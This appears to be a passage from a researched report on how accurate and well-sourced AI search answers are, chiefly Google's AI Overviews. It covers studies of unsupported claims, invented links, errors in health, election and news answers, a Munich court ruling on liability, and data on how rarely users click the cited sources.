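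Google therefore cannot remove unsupported claims just by citing better websites, because the model introduces many of them as it writes. It can add a detail missing from the source as easily when it cites a Reuters report as when it cites a blog post. Readers also cannot assume that a sentence accurately reflects its source just because the source is respected.

Source quality still matters, because a claim that matches a careful news report is more likely to be true than one that matches a careless report.

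### From claims to whole answers

An error rate of one claim in nine sounds modest, but people read whole answers. The overviews contained about 13 claims each. If every claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, the chance that an overview had at least one such claim would be:

1 − 0.89¹³ = 0.78

Xu and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in 58.1% of the 7,491 overviews they could check. The other 3,141 (41.9%) had full support for every claim.

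The calculation gives too high a figure because unsupported claims tend to occur in the same overviews. If the engine finds poor pages for a question, several claims in the answer are likely to be unsupported. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support, and in 64 none did. Overviews also vary in length, up to 64 claims, and short ones are less likely to contain an unsupported claim. Overviews with at least one unsupported claim had about 2.5 on average, when about 1.8 would be expected if errors were independent.

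This is slightly better for readers than it might be, because more answers are entirely faithful to their sources. But when one claim in an answer is unsupported, the others are more likely to be unsupported too, so a reader who finds one such claim has reason to distrust the rest.

### A third or a ninth

Oumi's test of Google's overviews found 33% of claims unsupported, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. Four differences between the studies could explain the gap.

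Oumi used difficult factual questions, while Xu and colleagues used trending searches. Dozens of news reports state the kick-off time of a popular game, and an overview can take it from any of them. There may be only one or two pages about an obscure museum, so the model has to fill in more details itself.

Oumi also accepted support only from the passages that Google's citations pointed to. If the model took a date from the next paragraph, the date would count as unsupported. Webb acknowledges that Google may use text outside those passages.

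The units differ too. Webb says the check runs sentence by sentence, and a sentence can contain several facts. At the rate found in the trending searches, a sentence with three independent facts would have a 30% chance of containing an unsupported one. If Oumi's sentences contained that many facts, this alone could explain much of the gap.

Finally, the judges may classify the same claim differently. Oumi's model has separate labels for claims that are "inferred", "embellishment" or "common knowledge", while the other study's judge might class such a claim as vague. Running both judges on the same overviews would show how much each difference affects the results.

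The studies' results are much closer for whole answers than for individual claims. In Oumi's study, 842 of the 1,472 correct overviews (57%) had at least one unsupported claim, compared with 58% of all overviews in the study of trending searches. The overviews in Oumi's study had a higher error rate per claim, but only three claims each.

The 11% rate is closer to the chance that a reader who searches all the cited pages will fail to find a claim, while the 33% rate is closer to the chance for a reader who looks up an obscure fact and reads only the passage that Google highlights.

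Older figures come from stricter or looser tests again:

| Study | What it checked | Where support could come from | Judge | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentences from four engines, 2023 | Pages cited in that sentence | People | 51.5% |
| Venkit and colleagues | Relevant statements from five search modes | Any listed source | Language model | 41% to 77% |
| Webb | Claims in AI Overviews, obscure facts, 2026 | Passages the citations point to | Language model | 67% |
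| Xu and colleagues | Atomic claims in AI Overviews, trending searches, 2026 | Full text of any cited page | Language model | 89% |

The 2026 test was more lenient than the 2023 test, so the rise from 51.5% to 89% does not show that citations improved. The 2023 test counted a sentence as supported only if the citation attached to it supported it, while the 2026 test counted support from any source in the list. An overview could attach every link to the wrong sentence and still score 100% on the 2026 test.

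In Webb's figures, about half of the claims in wrong overviews were unsupported, compared with just under a third in correct ones. An unsupported claim is therefore a weak sign that the overview is wrong. Because most overviews were correct, nearly nine in ten unsupported claims appeared in an overview that answered the question correctly.

### Wrong links

All these tests require a page to compare with the answer, but sometimes the link goes to the wrong page or to no page at all.

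In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of news excerpts. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review the next month, describes the method. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave each tool an excerpt from every article. They asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all.

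The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its responses. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

Many links did not lead to the original publisher's page even when the tool had named the right article. Grok 3's citations led to error pages for 154 of the 200 prompts. Other links went to copies on Yahoo News or AOL, which give the reader the text but send the original publisher no visitors. Licensing deals did not reliably help. The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s owner had a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts.

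The researchers chose only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original among its first three results. This shows the task was possible, but it also means Google could not fail, so the test does not fairly compare its error rate with those of the answer engines. Also, few people use an answer engine to trace a quotation. The results were consistent with the centre's November 2024 test of ChatGPT. The products tested date from early 2025, and their models have changed a great deal since.

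### Links that never existed

A dead link may point to a page that someone has taken down, or to an address that a model made up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* separates the two with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed; if not, the researchers count the link as invented.

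They applied this to ten systems that had answered 100 research questions:

| System | Links per question | Invented | Real but now dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 113 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI, deep research | 41 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Eight models with ordinary search | 3 to 24 | 3.0% to 8.8% | 0% to 5.2% |

At these rates, a typical Gemini report would contain about 15 invented links, and an OpenAI report one or two.

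The paper concludes that deep research agents invent a larger share of their links than models with ordinary search do (10.7% against 4.8%). But the 10.7% pools links from two very different agents, and nearly three-quarters of those links came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than most of the ordinary search models did, so the evidence is against Gemini's agent rather than deep research in general.

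The researchers call their rates lower bounds, which is doubtful. The archive has not saved every page, so a real page that it missed would count as invented. A slow server could also make a live page look dead. The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

About 110 links from four OpenAI models with ordinary search failed, and the archive had no copy of any of them. A slightly outdated search index would have returned at least some pages that had once existed, so the models may have written these addresses from memory, imitating how a site's addresses usually look.

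In a larger test, three newer models answered questions from 32 academic and professional fields and produced 168,021 links, of which 8.2% did not work. The failure rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Individual models varied more between fields. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4% of links failed in mathematics and 17% in healthcare and medicine.

### More searches, less support

*Cited but Not Verified* tested whether the pages behind working links support the text that cites them. The researchers built a deep research agent, ran it with 14 different models on 130 research questions, and used a model to judge each cited page. A citation failed if the page contradicted the claim or did not mention it, or if the verdict was uncertain.

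| Model | Links that work | Relevant pages | Pages that support the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer and larger models did not always do better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, beat GPT-5.4 by 21 points. GPT-5 Mini produced the most citations and had the lowest support of any OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model.

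The researchers then limited how many times an agent could use its search tools, from 2 calls to 150:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Citation support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 42. The researchers think models get worse at matching facts to their source pages as the number of pages grows. That would fit the results, since the links kept working and the pages stayed relevant throughout.

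Some of the fall may come from how the program assigns citations. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. An agent that does more searches probably writes longer passages, which contain more sentences the citation was never meant to cover. The judge also read only the first 5,000 characters of each page when assessing relevance. If it did the same when assessing support, it would have missed facts further down the page, and a deeper search may turn up more of those facts.

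The most extreme figure, 16.7% for GPT-5.4, deserves particular caution. In the main test, the leading models seem to have made between 73 and 211 tool calls, yet GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than any of its scores above two calls in the second experiment. The paper does not give the number of citations at each depth, so chance could also explain some of the smaller changes. However, both models' scores fell, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same in both tests, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

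Judging by the comparison between models, a long report with hundreds of links is no better supported than a short one, and may well be worse.

### Whether the model used the page

A page can support a sentence that the model did not take from it. The citation looks the same whether the engine wrote from the retrieved pages and cited them as it went, or wrote first, partly from what the model learned in training, and then searched for pages that supported the text.

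Whether a model searches before or after it generates an answer matters most when sources conflict. Suppose a model uses its training data to generate the claim that a weedkiller is safe for pets, then searches for a page to cite. It will probably find one, even if most vets disagree. Citation recall and precision would both be perfect because the page supports the claim, but the reader will think that the engine consulted the evidence before it reached a conclusion.

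Outsiders can rarely tell which of these happened, except when a link is invented, because the model can't have used a page that never existed. The 2023 engines often closely copied the wording of the pages that supported their answers, which suggests that they drew on those pages. A stronger test would be to remove a cited page and check whether the answer changes.

According to *Cited but Not Verified*, Saxena and colleagues compared the two ways of citing in 2025 and found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness, so neither is clearly better.

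Even when the model really used the source it cites, the answer can leave out the source's relationship with its subject. An answer might recommend a lawnmower based on a review whose author earns a commission on each sale. In *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) count this as a fault only if the source has a relationship with its subject, the answer adopts the source's claim, the relationship would affect how a reader takes the claim, and the answer doesn't mention it. A manufacturer's page is a good source for a mower's weight if the answer makes clear whose page it is.

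If any of the four points is unknown, Zhou and colleagues leave the case undecided, so they do not count a source as independent merely because nobody found a tie. They have tested their program only on made-up records, so their results cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is.

### Tested fixes

Dead and invented links are the easiest fault to fix, because a program can try to open them. In the study that used the Wayback Machine, three models had a tool called urlhealth, which checks whether a link works and whether the archive has a copy. The models could use it while answering 435 questions and replace any link that failed.

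A tool of 83 lines of code cut the share of links that did not work from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because the site blocked automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a browser, 11% were dead. About 1% to 3% of all links therefore probably still failed, which is a large improvement on the original rates.

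GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, benefited less. It called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already rejected, in one case through 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of its final links did not work.

The experiment did not test whether the replacement pages supported the text. A model that has to replace a dead link might choose a live page that is on the right subject but does not support the text, which would be harder to spot than a dead link. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* also suggests letting models cite only pages they have visited. That would prevent invented links, but the researchers have not tried it.

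Checking support automatically is harder, because most claims are supported and even a fairly accurate checker can flag more good claims than bad ones. The program SemanticCite classifies whether a source supports a citation with 84% accuracy, according to the same paper. In 100 claims from overviews like those in the trending searches, about 11 would be unsupported and 89 supported. If SemanticCite were equally accurate on both kinds, an engine that deleted every claim it flagged would remove about 9 of the unsupported claims and 14 of the supported ones.

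The checker that Xu and colleagues built looks more promising, since it was right about all 60 claims in their sample that it judged unsupported. Google could run something similar before it shows an overview, and drop or mark the claims that fail. Every search would then take more time and computing power. Xu and colleagues also used their checker only to measure overviews, not to correct them.

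## Errors about health, news and people, and who is liable

A wrong answer about a medicine or a voter registration deadline can do much more harm than a wrong date for a museum's opening, so several groups have tested AI answers on these subjects separately. False answers can also harm people who never used the engine, such as the owner of a firm that an overview wrongly links to fraud.

### Baby care and pregnancy

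Hu and colleagues audited Google searches about baby care and pregnancy, using 1,037 questions from a public collection of Bing searches. They added 157 yes-or-no questions, each worded three ways, such as whether infants can have juice, whether it is safe, and whether it is unsafe. They ran all 1,508 questions over two days in April 2025, without logging in. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of them and a featured snippet for 32.5%.

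Google's two answers appeared together for 322 questions, so the researchers could check whether they agreed. The researchers compared the full texts, then only the phrases that Google highlights, because a hurried reader may read nothing else.

| Type of disagreement | Full answers | Highlighted phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct opposites, such as safe and unsafe | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Different numbers, times or amounts | 18.7% | 23.2% |
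| Other conflicts, such as different conditions or levels of risk | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| Total | 32.3% | 40.7% |

Only about six of the 322 pairs of answers directly contradicted each other. Most conflicts were over numbers, and they affected 57% of the full answers to questions starting with "when". Some conflicts hardly matter, such as how long baby acne lasts, but others could. For example, an answer about eating feta while pregnant is risky if it doesn't say that the cheese must be pasteurised.

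The 32.3% measures how often the paired answers conflicted, not how often they were wrong, because the researchers had no medical answer key. If exactly one answer in every conflicting pair was wrong, and each feature was at fault equally often, about 16% of these overviews would be wrong. That estimate may be off, because good sources can give different ranges for the same thing and answers that agree can both be wrong. Deciding what counted as a conflict also took judgment. Three people graded the pairs, and their agreement on a test sample was 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

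Only 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets advised the reader to consult a health professional. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which questions need such advice, and a parent asking when babies start to smile probably doesn't need it. Overviews included the advice more often when the question was about safety. Between 13% and 21% of answers to the reworded yes-or-no questions clearly stated that seeing a professional was important, compared with at most 9% for the other types of question. Even so, most answers about whether something is safe for a baby or a pregnant woman lacked this advice.

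The code of the results pages also contained 157 overviews that Google had generated and then hidden. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible overviews, and only 31% agreed with the snippet, compared with 67% of the visible ones. Many of the hidden overviews contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google's filter therefore removed some of the worst answers, and the conflicts in the table come from overviews it did not hide.

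The researchers also found no evidence that overviews leaned towards the wording of the question, based on 118 questions for which all three versions produced an overview. Wong and colleagues, however, found large differences in sources when they asked why a medical procedure was safe or dangerous. The form of the question may explain the different findings, since asking "why is it dangerous?" assumes the procedure is dangerous in a way that "is it unsafe?" does not.

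### The Guardian's investigation

In January 2026 The Guardian published an investigation of health overviews. Its reporters ran a range of medical searches and showed the results to charities, medical experts and patient groups, according to Search Engine Journal. Several of them found misleading or incorrect advice.

One overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Many such patients struggle to keep their weight up, so the advice could leave them weaker. Another overview answered a question about the normal range for liver blood tests with "masses of numbers, little context", in the newspaper's words, quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*. It did not account for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity, so each number might match its source and still mislead someone whose normal range is different.

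Google replied that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the "vast majority" of overviews are factual and helpful. The investigation cannot show whether most overviews are accurate, because reporters looking for bad answers do not produce a representative sample. But Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google also removed the overviews for two searches about normal liver test results. This is a limited remedy, because people can word questions about liver tests in many other ways.

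The Guardian later found that Google's health warning did not appear when users first saw the medical advice, and that it sat below the overview in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny either point, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. Google says overviews tell people when it is important to seek expert advice.

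### News

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Poor sourcing affected 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The graders knew the news well, but they worked for organisations that compete with these products for an audience.

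Forum AI, whose chief executive is Meta's former head of news partnerships, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in a study published in May 2026. It found that answers about elections failed "on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% had at least one factual error, so more than half of the answers must have failed only on bias or choice of sources, where the result depends heavily on the grader's standards. Anthropic said it would welcome reviewing the data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

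### How to vote

Questions about how to vote are easier to grade, because election offices publish the answers. But they are hard for an answer engine, because the rules differ between states and change between elections. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models with web search in June 2026 for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation. They asked each model 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers.

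Fifteen of the 20 questions were ones an ordinary voter might ask, for example about registration, identification or voting by mail. The researchers used official sources to write complete answers to these in advance. A language model then flagged possible faults in the models' answers, and seven analysts graded each one.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
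|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | about 63% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

Every model did worse in Spanish, mostly because it left out exceptions or details a voter would need. The approximate Spanish figures are calculated from the changes and averages the researchers report.

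Of the English answers, 6% were outdated and another 6% were inaccurate in other ways. One in five of DeepSeek's answers relied on past elections. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as November 4, 2026, a day late. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12% of answers could have seriously misled a voter. That figure may be too low, because another 16% were incomplete, and their grading rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline.

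The other five questions for each state contained false or misleading claims, for example about voting machines or ballots cast by noncitizens. The models handled these better. None affirmed such a claim in more than 4% of its English answers, although Muse Spark avoided a clear position in 22% and Gemini in 18%. The models probably did better here because fact-checkers have rebutted the best-known claims many times, while a new deadline may appear on only one county website.

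As in Xu and colleagues' study of overviews, citing better sources did not reliably produce better answers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were about equally accurate despite citing very different numbers and types of sources. Muse Spark often cited Facebook and Instagram, but the answers that cited them were inaccurate about as often as its other answers.

These rates probably overstate the problem for the country as a whole, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies. They asked each question only once. They reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the public apps. Only Muse Spark's answers came from the public chatbot, so its last-place ranking is not based on a fair comparison.

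In the June test, 12% of the English answers were outdated or inaccurate, a much lower share than in a 2024 test of five models, in which experts rated more than half of the election answers inaccurate. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reports that four of the five wrongly said people in Nevada could not register to vote in the last weeks before an election, although the state has allowed registration on election day since 2019. The models have probably improved, but part of the gap may come from differences between the tests.

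An answer engine could reduce the harm from its errors by sending voters to their election office. In a 2026 test, ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time, according to the States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*. They also did not give complete and consistent answers to common voter questions.

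### Children

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, rated AI Overviews and AI Mode an "Unacceptable Risk" for children in July 2026. Its researchers set up Google accounts for users aged 11 and 15 and switched on SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit results. They ran more than 2,600 searches and reviewed over 2,100 AI responses, according to *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026).

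The researchers found invented and inaccurate information, instructions for making deepfakes, and poor responses to searches that suggested a mental health crisis. One answer gave an outdated crisis hotline. They also criticised overviews for doing pupils' homework, which can harm learning even when the answers are correct. The rating covers eight principles, from safety to the use of data, so it does not show how often the answers were false.

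Google called many of the searches "ambiguous and contrived" and said the report did not reflect how people use Search. It had made similar objections to Oumi's accuracy test and to the hot dog experiment. The objection matters for estimates of how often children see such answers, but less for the hotline, because a child in crisis needs a working number even if such searches are rare. One might also expect an 11-year-old to type ambiguous searches. Parents have little control over AI overviews, because they are part of the search page and remain there with SafeSearch on.

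### The Munich ruling

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich issued a preliminary injunction ordering Google to stop making a series of false claims about a publishing house and its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026). Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation.

In January, someone searched for the publishing house's name together with *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices, lured customers into paid subscriptions and often changed its name. It also linked the publishers to companies they had no connection with. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher. Google's model had apparently confused them with someone else.

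The publishers' lawyer complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form, so the lawyer sent the complaint again. On February 10 a search still produced much the same text. Two weeks later Google asked for more information.

The main legal issue was whether the overview was Google's own statement. German law distinguishes between someone who directly causes an infringement and someone who only contributes to it. Courts had put search engines in the second group, so Google had to act only after learning of an obvious infringement on a page in its results. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, reasoned in 2018 that people need search engines to make sensible use of the internet, and that a duty to check every page would threaten the search engines' existence.

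The Munich court rejected Google's argument that an overview also only displays other people's information. The overview answered the query in its own words and arranged the material under headings that none of the linked pages used. "Above all", the court said, it contained claims that appeared in none of those pages. The court held Google responsible for the result because Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms.

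The court then explained why the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply:

- Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it, without contacting the people who wrote them.
- The internet remains usable without overviews, because the list of links already makes its contents manageable.
- The publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims that those websites had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious infringements, nobody might be answerable for the rest.

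Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a chance to disprove a statement does not usually free the speaker from liability. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines that people read without turning to the article. An overview makes sense by itself, and these overviews gave no sign that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

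### What the ruling covers

The court did not award damages. The publishers had asked for an order to stop, which under German law does not require Google to be at fault. The court suggested that Google's duty to check an overview might begin only after someone points out a possible infringement, but it did not need to decide this, because the publishers had complained twice.

An overview can also repeat a falsehood that appears on a cited page. The ruling partly covers this, because it shows that a claim can be unlawful even when a source supports it. Google pointed to customer reviews that complained about the publishers' service, and some of the claims may have come from those reviews. The court still held Google responsible, because the overview had presented the complaints as its own statements. Since the claims could seriously damage a business, Google had to show that they were probably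 true, and reviews by unknown customers were not enough.

The publishers lost on two points. First, they had not shown that a claim about their working with a debt collection firm was false, and the court did not consider it damaging enough to require Google to prove it was true. Second, they objected to the suggestion that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, which a reader might infer but neither overview stated. The court said it could prohibit an implied claim only if it was factual and readers would be bound to infer it. It would therefore be much harder to challenge an overview for a misleading choice of facts than for inventing them.

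The court accepted that Google can in principle rely on freedom of expression, but gave this less weight because an algorithm's output does not express anyone's conviction. Security Management overstates the ruling when it reports that the court denied AI statements any free speech protection. The claim about dubious practices counted as an opinion, and it failed mainly because it rested on the false link to other companies.

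Google planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). A spokesperson said that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate and that the decision was not final.

Other German courts have ruled on similar questions. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the rulings as converging, although they rest on different laws. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable under competition law for a false overview, but it dismissed a surgeon's complaint because the overview was not false (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*). The same month, a Hamburg court applied personality rights, which protect a person's or company's reputation, to a chatbot's invented claim. In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm found a similar duty in the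 law on unfair competition and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That appeal could produce the federal court's first guidance on the issue, though on a different legal basis from the Munich case.

### American law

Search engines have broader protection in the United States. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In 2016 a federal appeals court applied this rule to a Google result that showed the words "indecency with a child" just before Colin O'Kroley's name. The snippet had run together text about two unrelated court cases. O'Kroley lost because the words came from another website.

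Section 230 immunity is harder to apply to an overview, because the model writes new sentences. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside it, but the court decided the case without ruling on Section 230. The invented claims in the Munich case would strongly support his view because no other website had provided them, while an overview that closely follows a false page would support it less.

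A company without immunity can still win under ordinary defamation law. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against the radio host Mark Walters, who had sued because ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and ChatGPT's warnings that it could make mistakes also helped OpenAI. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that the answer had harmed him. The Munich court, by contrast, gave little weight to what users supposedly know about AI. The products also differ, since Walters's case involved one reader of a chatbot, while Google may show an overview to anyone who looks up a company.

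Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, brought a lawsuit that is closer to the Munich case. The company sued Google in 2025 over an overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing it, and says it lost customers because of the false claim.

### What regulators require

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule that every AI search answer must be accurate. The Munich court found that the EU's AI Act did not help the publishers, because the provisions that might apply only let them complain to a market surveillance authority. The Act sets accuracy requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, but ordinary web search is not in that class.

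Two other EU laws cover part of the problem. The General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate, which could help a person if an engine makes false claims about them. It did not help the publishers, because it protects people, not companies. The Digital Services Act requires the largest search engines, including Google, to assess and reduce serious risks to public health and elections. A regulator could use it against an engine that often gives dangerous medical advice, but a single wrong answer would not breach that duty.

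American regulators can act against companies that deceive consumers, but no federal law limits the error rate of AI search or requires companies to publish it. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend that policymakers encourage transparency and independent testing, which would at least let outsiders compare products before an election.

Defamation law protects the people and companies that an answer describes, not the users who rely on it. The publishers could sue over an overview that named them. A voter who missed a deadline because an answer gave the wrong date would need a different legal claim, and would have to prove that the answer caused them to miss it.

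## Whether users check the answers, and what they learn

The harm from false and unsupported AI answers depends partly on how often people check other sources, and on how readily they believe the answer when they don't. For example, a voter who reads the wrong deadline in an AI answer is not harmed if she then finds the right one on the election office's website.

### How often people open the sources

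In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. They made 91,121 visits to Google results pages. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) repeated the searches in April to see which ones brought up an AI Overview, then looked at what each person had done next.

| Next action | Pages with an overview | Pages without one |
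|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | n/a |
| Closed or left the browser | 26% | 16% |

In most of the remaining visits people searched again or went to a site that was not in the results.

Xu and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in 58% of overviews. At that rate, about 580 of the overviews seen in 1,000 visits would contain an unsupported claim. If people are no more likely to check a faulty overview than a sound one, they would open a cited source for about six of those 580.

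The true click rates are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each overview and matched clicks from March against results pages collected in April. A click on a page that had dropped out of the results in between would look like a visit to an unrelated site. Some searches may also have shown an overview in only one of the two months. Random errors of this sort would make the gap between the two columns look smaller than it was.

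Google said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. The panel's recruiters sampled home addresses to make the panel as representative as possible, so Google would need more evidence than it gave to show that the sample was skewed. There is a stronger objection to treating the figures as the effect of overviews.

Some of the gap between 15% and 8% could come from the searches themselves, because Google tends to show overviews for questions. In the researchers' statistical model, people who typed a question were less likely to click a result than people who typed something else, even when no overview appeared, and more likely to end their session. Someone who searches for "how tall is Mount Everest" may read the height in a snippet and leave, while someone who searches for "bank login" has to click.

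Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for each query's length, whether it was a question, whether it had a noun and a verb, and how often each person clicked in general. The odds of a click were still about half as high with an overview, though the gap was a little smaller for longer queries. This makes it more plausible that overviews reduce clicks, but the researchers say their data cannot support a causal claim. Two questions of the same length can differ in ways the model does not capture, such as whether a single number would answer them.

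### An experiment that removed the overviews

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem by deciding at random who saw overviews. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a computer, and had them install an extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 396 people, Google worked as usual. For 374, the extension deleted each overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

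Assignment to the groups was random, so people who saw overviews should have had much the same habits and questions as people who did not. The extension also recorded when an overview would have appeared, which let the researchers compare the same kinds of search in both groups.

| Type of search | Measure | Normal Google | Overviews removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers an overview | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
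| Triggers an overview | Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Triggers no overview | Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Triggers no overview | Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

When an AI overview appeared, it cut non-advertising clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without such a click by a third. The figures are 39.8% and 34.5% in the paper's June 2026 revision.

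Both groups saw the same pages for searches that triggered no overview, so a large difference in behaviour on those searches would have meant that the groups were unlike each other or that the extension was affecting people in some other way. The differences were small and not significant. As far as the researchers could tell, people also did not react to being in an experiment, since more than 95% of both groups had noticed no change or were not sure.

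The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. There, clicks per search were 0.32 with the overview and 0.60 without it. For overviews further down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. Google chooses the position and may put overviews lower for searches where people want to visit a site anyway, so these results do not prove that moving an overview down would restore the clicks.

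The drop is close to what the Pew data suggested, although the people, year and method all differed. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used a third method, comparing traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages. They also found a drop, with overviews reducing traffic to the English articles by about 15%, as Xu and colleagues report. That design is weaker than a randomised experiment because something else could have affected the English articles at the same time.

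Overviews also appear more often now. They came up for 18% of searches in the Pew data and 42% in the experiment ten months later, though the samples differ. Even if their effect on each search has stayed the same, it now applies to many more searches.

The participants were paid members of an online research panel, all on computers, so the results may not carry over exactly to phones.

### What a missing click means

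A person who does not click may already have found what they wanted. Search companies call this "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, explains that neither a click nor its absence shows whether a search succeeded, since a click can lead to a useless page. Scrolling, rewording the query and time spent on a page are also hard to interpret out of context.

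But a search can succeed in this sense even when the answer is wrong. Someone who believed the overview that said Hulk Hogan was alive would have left the page as satisfied as someone who got a correct answer, and their click data would look the same.

The 38% drop also does not mean that checking fell by 38%, because without an overview people often have to open a page to get any answer, and most of those visits are not attempts to verify something they have already read. Clicks on the sources inside an overview are closer to checking. In their later summary of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that these made up about 8% of all clicks. If "all clicks" means clicks on results pages with an overview, that is about three for every 100 such searches, compared with one in 100 visits in the Pew data. Even some of those readers probably wanted more detail and did not doubt the answer.

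The drop does measure how much less often people see a source in its own words. A gardener who opens a page about a weedkiller may notice a warning about pets that she wasn't looking for and that wasn't in the AI overview.

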